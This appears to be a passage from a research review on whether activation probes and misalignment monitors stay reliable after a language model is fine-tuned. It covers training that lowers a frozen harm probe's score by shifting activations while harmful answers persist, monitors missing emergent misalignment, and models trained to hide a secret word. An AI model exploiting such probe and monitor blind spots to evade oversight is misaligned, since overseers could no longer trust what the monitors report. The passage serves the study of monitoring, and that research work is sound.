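Gilg and colleagues consider this consistent with fine-tuning having created a preference structure at least partly distinct from the assistant's. They contrast the result with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 between prompted characters, and leave open whether it would hold for other models and characters. The result rules out the simple explanation that both probes only detected topics and both models represented topics in the same way. In that case, each probe should have ranked the other model's preferred topics low, and both correlations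 would have been clearly negative unless topics explain little of the utilities. Several other explanations remain.

Noisy utilities are the easiest explanation to assess. The fine-tuned model's occasional refusals made its utilities less reliable, which may be one reason its own probe reached only 0.71. If noise explained the whole shortfall from 0.94, it would multiply every correlation with the sadist's utilities by about 0.76. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.38, far above the observed −0.10, and the sampling error with 1,207 tasks is only about 0.03. Noise therefore can't have hidden transfer as strong as that found among Gemma's characters.

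A more serious problem is that Gilg and colleagues don't report how the sadist's utilities correlate with the assistant's. Suppose this correlation is −0.6. A frozen probe with unchanged scores would then correlate with the sadist's utilities at about 0.94 × −0.6 = −0.56. The observed −0.10 is much higher, so the probe's scores would have shifted partly toward the new preferences. For example, a score that weights the new utilities by 0.34 and the old ones by 0.66 (both in standard units) would correlate at about −0.10 with the new and 0.86 with the old. If the two sets of utilities were uncorrelated, an unchanged probe would give a correlation of about 0, and −0.10 would not be evidence of transfer. Correlating the frozen probe's scores with the old utilities too would help distinguish these cases.

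The sadist also had a persona prompt and the assistant didn't, so the change in weights or the change in prompt could have disrupted the probe. The correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 can't rule out an effect of the prompt, because they come from Gemma, a smaller model with a different architecture. Persona prompts may affect Qwen's probe differently. In the earlier test with harmful requests, an evil persona reversed the probe's ranking on Gemma but only weakened it on Qwen.

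Finally, fine-tuning may have changed the activations broadly enough that many old probes would fail, whatever they measure. The training used far fewer samples than the 800,000 after which Tsatsos's harm probes still worked, but the number of samples is a poor predictor of how far activations move. Duan found that even training with low-rank adapters often disrupted frozen safety probes.

### Controls for the sadist experiment

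Testing the original Qwen with the sadist prompt and the fine-tuned Qwen without it would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights. The second test is feasible because half of the sadist examples in training had no persona prompt. The researcher would first need to check that the fine-tuned model still prefers harmful tasks without the prompt, then collect its choices and fit new utilities.

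To test for general drift, the researcher could transfer an unrelated probe alongside the value probe. The unrelated probe should predict something that fine-tuning cannot change, such as the length of a task or how difficult people find it, so that its labels remain correct. It should also be about as accurate as the value probe on the original model. A probe that separates two topics almost perfectly could still work after a shift large enough to disrupt a finer ranking, so its success would be weak evidence against drift.

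The table shows what each explanation predicts. The value probe "works" in a condition if it predicts the utilities measured there better than the assistant's utilities do.

| Explanation | Value probe on original Qwen with sadist prompt | Value probe on fine-tuned Qwen without prompt | Unrelated probe on fine-tuned Qwen without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt disrupted the probe | Fails | Works | Works |
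| The activations drifted in general | Works | Fails | Fails |
| The preferences use a different direction | Works | Fails | Works |

A mixture of causes would give intermediate correlations, so the researcher should compare their sizes and not just label each one a success or failure. Collecting every set of choices twice would show how much noise lowers each correlation.

The last row would support Gilg and colleagues' reading, but it would not show where in the model the change arose. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a method that could help locate it. They compared released pairs of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on the Knobe effect, the human tendency to judge harmful side effects as more intentional than beneficial ones. The models rated intention from 0 to 10 in 80 short scenarios. The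 pretrained models gave similar ratings to harmful and beneficial side effects, while the fine-tuned models rated harmful ones as more intentional.

Raimondi and colleagues then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the pretrained model's. Doing this at a single critical layer removed the bias. They conclude that the bias is localised in particular layers. But the copied activations also contain the results of all the pretrained model's earlier layers, so the experiment shows only that the fine-tuned model's later layers do not produce the bias by themselves.

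The same substitution could help locate the source of the sadist's preferences. A researcher could give both models the sadist prompt, run the original Qwen up to layer 38, where Gilg and colleagues read the probes, and then run the fine-tuned model's remaining layers on the result. If the choices become those of the original model, the sadist's preferences depend on changes at or below layer 38, where a probe might detect them. If the choices remain sadistic, the fine-tuned layers above are enough to produce them, and the frozen probe's failure at layer 38 may have little to do with why the model makes those choices.

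## Controlled fine-tuning experiments: how training moves the activations

Researchers who run the fine-tuning themselves can choose the data, save the model at intervals, and measure its activations and behaviour together. With released models, they often have to guess which difference in data, prompts or training method caused a result. In some controlled experiments, activations moved along a probe's direction with little change in behaviour, while in others behaviour changed a lot but newly trained probes were as accurate as before.

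### Training a model to lower a probe's score

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes experiments that used a probe for harmful text as the training signal. Both models readily answered harmful requests. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 had never learned to refuse them, and the researchers had removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B Instruct. The training had four steps:

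1. Fit a linear probe on 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, so that tokens in harmful completions score above 0 and the others below.
2. Let the model answer harmful and benign prompts, and compute the score z of every token in its answers.
3. Adjust a low-rank adapter to reduce the average of max(0, 1 + z), while a second penalty keeps the model's replies to ordinary instructions close to the original ones.
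4. Repeat for up to 50 steps, either keeping the probe frozen or updating it after each step.

The probe loss reaches zero when every token scores −1 or less. A large enough offset shared by all activations achieves this even if the model keeps writing the same answers.

This is roughly what happened with the frozen probe. Its scores dropped for both harmful and benign completions until the harmful average fell below the threshold and the probe stopped flagging harmful completions. The two classes remained separable, and the model still gave many harmful answers. On 100 test requests, the model's average harm score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

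Anyone relying on the frozen probe's threshold would have wrongly concluded from these measurements that the harmfulness was gone. The AUROC would have been a better guide, because shifting every score by the same amount does not change it.

The table shows the harm scores on a second set of 40 requests and the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted to each model after training. Each trained version shown was the least harmful on the first set of requests among those that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability.

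| Training signal | Harm score, Mistral | New probe's AUROC | Harm score, Llama | New probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated probe | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| New probe at every step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Harm fell somewhat even with the frozen probe, so the probe greatly exaggerated a modest change. Harm fell much further when the probes were updated during training. An offset then improves the model's score only until the next update, which moves the threshold along with the activations. The probes' directions turned by up to about 90° during this training, far more than between released models.

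Despite this large rotation, a new probe detected harmful text about as well as before. A model's behaviour can therefore change without making harmful text harder to decode from its activations. One reason is that the test used stored completions, whose labels depend only on the text. A model that has stopped writing harmful text can still recognise it, just as a model with new preferences can still represent what made a task attractive to the original model. The new probes' AUROC was also almost the same after both kinds of training, so a researcher could not have used it to tell which kind had changed the behaviour.

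The lower harm scores don't show that the models came to value harmlessness either. In the versions trained with continuously updated probes, at most 1% of replies were explicit refusals. One model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, claiming that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Many other replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

Fine-tuning on just 400 benign conversations undid the improvement. It raised the harm score of the Llama version trained with a new probe at every step from 0.08 to 0.91, but raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12.

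Fine-tuning that brings back a model's old behaviour may not bring back its old internal state. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering direction written into their weights. Later fine-tuning weakened the steered behaviour, in some cases substantially, but reversed at most 0.79% of the edit in any of 20 runs. The amount of old behaviour that returned did not correlate significantly with the amount of the edit that was reversed.

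The training-against-probes paper also reports an honesty experiment in which the replies stayed coherent. Training Qwen3-14B against continuously updated linear probes for dishonesty raised its score from 0.47 to 0.63 on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The AUROC of a new probe fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

In these experiments, training favoured any change that lowered the probe's score, so the optimiser was bound to find an offset if one was available. Ordinary preference edits do not train against a probe. The frozen-probe result therefore shows that a probe can fail this way, but not how often it does after ordinary fine-tuning.

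### Traces of ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary training can also cause offsets, particularly when the data covers a single topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models trained on such data, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, while others had learned to give bad advice, love cats or hide a secret word.

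For each model, they ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the original and fine-tuned versions and, at each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two versions' activations. They then added this average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated prompts. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice began promoting high-growth stocks.

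An AI agent that received these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results succeeded in 39%, even with 50 prompts. The activations thus contained clear information about the training topic even when the text was unrelated to it.

If a value probe gives any weight to the fine-tuning topic, its scores will shift on every task. For example, if a probe scores finance slightly negatively, a model fine-tuned on financial advice may get lower scores for poetry and maths too.

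Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. Because every training document concerns the same topic, the model can improve its predictions by always representing that topic. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the training documents worsened in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary web text improved in two.

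Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces, and even 4,000 web texts added to 40,000 training documents had a substantial effect. However, the models then learned the intended facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces, so the risk is greatest for narrow preference edits. Broad training can still shift a probe's scores, as it did with the harm probes that Tsatsos applied to distilled models.

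Traces of this kind can also make a new probe look better than it is. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even while the models answered unrelated requests. But the training and test data included examples from the same copies, so the probes could have identified the copy instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva therefore treat the result as evidence of a trace in each model, not of a general way to read the word. A probe meant to detect an edited preference needs to be tested on fine-tuned models that were not used to train it.

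Reinforcement learning can change how active a feature is even when nobody intended to train it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual features in a model's activations while the model learned to solve maths problems. Features that initially correlated positively with reward generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of the change occurred within three to five steps.

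The paper predicts these changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its selection term is the change that arises because rewarded outputs have more of a trait than others, and its transmission term is the change in the trait itself. Predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.98. If a value probe's direction happened to be more active in correct solutions, training on maths could raise the probe's scores without anyone rewarding a preference.

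### Shifts that predict a change in behaviour

Some shifts do help predict how a model will behave. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used activation directions for traits such as "evil" to monitor and predict personality changes during fine-tuning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested one such direction alongside a method that uses seven. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

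To find the seven directions, they ran each original model with system prompts that encouraged or discouraged honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy or confidence. The direction for each trait was the difference between the average activations under the encouraging and discouraging prompts. They then fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved checkpoints along the way. For each checkpoint, they averaged the activations on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far this average had moved along each direction.

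Nghiem and colleagues trained a regression model on data from four fine-tuning datasets to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares this monitor with two simpler ones.

| What the monitor measured | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
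|---|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven trait directions | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the shift, ignoring direction | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The trait directions helped identify dangerous checkpoints, since seven directions for unrelated properties, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of them. But the size of the shift alone ranked checkpoints slightly better than the persona vector did, so part of the signal is how far training has moved the model.

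A further experiment separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and separately on benign answers to the same questions. Dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and benign ones to at most 0.46%. Yet the shift in activations after benign training was 72% as large as after dangerous training on Llama and 65% as large on Qwen. Someone judging only by the size of the shift would have badly overestimated the misalignment caused by the benign data. The full monitor mostly avoided this error, raising false alarms at 0.9% of the safe checkpoints.

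This is the best evidence here that activation shifts are meaningful, but it concerns behaviour. The monitor was trained on answers rated by another language model, so it cannot show whether a model's values changed or only its answers. It also depends on dangerous examples in its training data. When Nghiem and colleagues removed nearly all of the datasets that reliably caused misalignment, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. Probes may also miss models trained to regard harmful conduct as right (Haralambiev, 2026).

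Interventions provide more direct evidence that a shift in activations can carry a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) told a model in its system prompt to love an animal, such as cats, and had it generate number sequences. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those sequences. The copy named cats as its favourite animal more often, although the sequences never mentioned cats.

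The training had moved the copy's activations in much the same direction as the system prompt had moved the first model's. Adding the copy's average shift to the original model largely reproduced the preference. Replacing the copy's activations along this direction with the original model's removed more than half of the effect. A copy trained on numbers from a model with a neutral prompt did not shift in this direction; the cosine similarity was only about 0.1.

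Adding the same vector on every prompt can thus account for much of a change in expressed preference. But learning such a vector need not change a model's preferences. When Blank and colleagues added random vectors to the first model's activations, fine-tuned copies learned those vectors too but acquired no recognisable trait.

### An early test against a known training signal

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained models on a reward they knew exactly, whereas most studies of preferences have to infer what a model has learned to favour. In one task, they used reinforcement learning to make small language models continue film reviews positively. They calculated the reward from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, adding up the ratings of the words in a text, dividing the sum by five and capping the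 result at ±10.

Marks and colleagues then compared activations for sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as a positive label, and the negated distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative label. They trained a regression to predict these labels from a simplified version of the activations, then compared its predictions with the true rewards. A negative prediction for a word with a positive rating would suggest that the language model had not learned the intended feedback.

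This avoids the circularity of value probes, because the reward does not depend on the model's choices. But the researchers supply the sign of each label, so some agreement between predictions and rewards is built in. A language model also distinguishes "great" from "awful" before any such training, so researchers would have to run the same test on the original model before attributing the agreement to the feedback. The comparison would be more informative if the reward conflicted with ordinary values, as it did in another of the study's tasks, which rewarded toxic replies.

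### Correcting for the shift

Suppose a preference edit lowers a frozen probe's score for maths tasks by 1.7. Of that fall, 0.8 is an offset that any similar training would cause, 0.4 is a real drop in how much the model values every task, and 0.5 is a real drop specific to maths. The table shows how much of the fall two common corrections would leave, assuming that maths is a small share of the tasks.

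| Correction | General offset | Fall for every task | Fall specific to maths | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Centring each model's activations | removed | removed | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subtracting the change in a value-neutral model | removed | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

**Centring** means subtracting each model's average activation over the same set of tasks from that model's activations. It takes almost no computation and requires no labels, but it removes any real change that affects all tasks equally. This often matters little for studying choices among the tasks, since those choices don't reveal such a change, but it matters if the researcher wants to know whether the model has become less willing to do all of them.

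Centring can also remove a change in relative preferences. Blank and colleagues found a shift that was the same for every prompt, yet it made the model favour one animal over others. After centring, a probe at that layer would miss the part of the preference that the shift caused. Researchers should therefore report the average shift separately and test whether adding it to the original model's activations changes that model's choices.

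**Recalibrating the threshold** fixes a probe that still ranks items correctly but labels too many or too few as positive. Nghiem and colleagues needed this when they applied their monitor to models in which all the weights had been trained, instead of just an adapter. The monitor's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. Setting a value probe's new threshold so that it classifies the same share of tasks as liked as before assumes that this share did not change, so it hides the same real changes that centring does.

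Recalibration with labelled examples avoids this assumption but takes more work. A monitor developed on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After Nghiem and colleagues refitted it with labelled fine-tuning runs of that model, it missed 16.4% of the dangerous checkpoints. Refitting did not restore reliable detection when a model was misaligned before the monitored training began.

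Refitting a value probe after fine-tuning corrects for both offsets and rotations in the activations. But the new probe's labels are the fine-tuned model's choices, so a change in the model's replies can be mistaken for a change in its values.

**Training a value-neutral comparison model** gives an estimate of the general offset. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data designed to encourage no particular trait and measured 24 behavioural traits. On Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training for an unrelated trait typically did, for example by making the model somewhat less caring towards users. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained for particular traits, the unintended changes tended to make it more like the base model it was built from.

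In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each for a different trait, and measured how each copy's average activation shifted on neutral prompts. A shared direction accounted for about half the length of each shift. The shifts for any two copies had a positive cosine, even when the traits were opposites. Removing the shared direction still left the shifts for opposite traits no more opposed than those for random pairs. Subtracting a neutral model's shift may therefore remove much of the general drift, but the direction of the remaining shift does not necessarily show which way a preference moved.

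Neutral data can also change a model's traits. When Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers that other models had written without being told to show a trait, its traits tended to move towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was 0.90 when Qwen3-8B wrote them and 0.71 when GPT-4.1-mini did. The comparison data should therefore come from the same model as the preference data, and match it in prompts, length and number of examples.

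One comparison run is not enough. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that during training on data with no intended preference, the probability of naming some animals rose, while for others it fell or spiked before returning towards its starting value. These probabilities fluctuated more for animals that the model named more often at the start, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A strong initial preference may therefore need a wider margin of error than a weak one.

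Suppose the three neutral runs in the example above lowered the average score by 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3. Their mean is still 0.8, but the edited model's fall of 1.2 lies within their range, so the researcher could no longer attribute the extra 0.4 to the preference edit.
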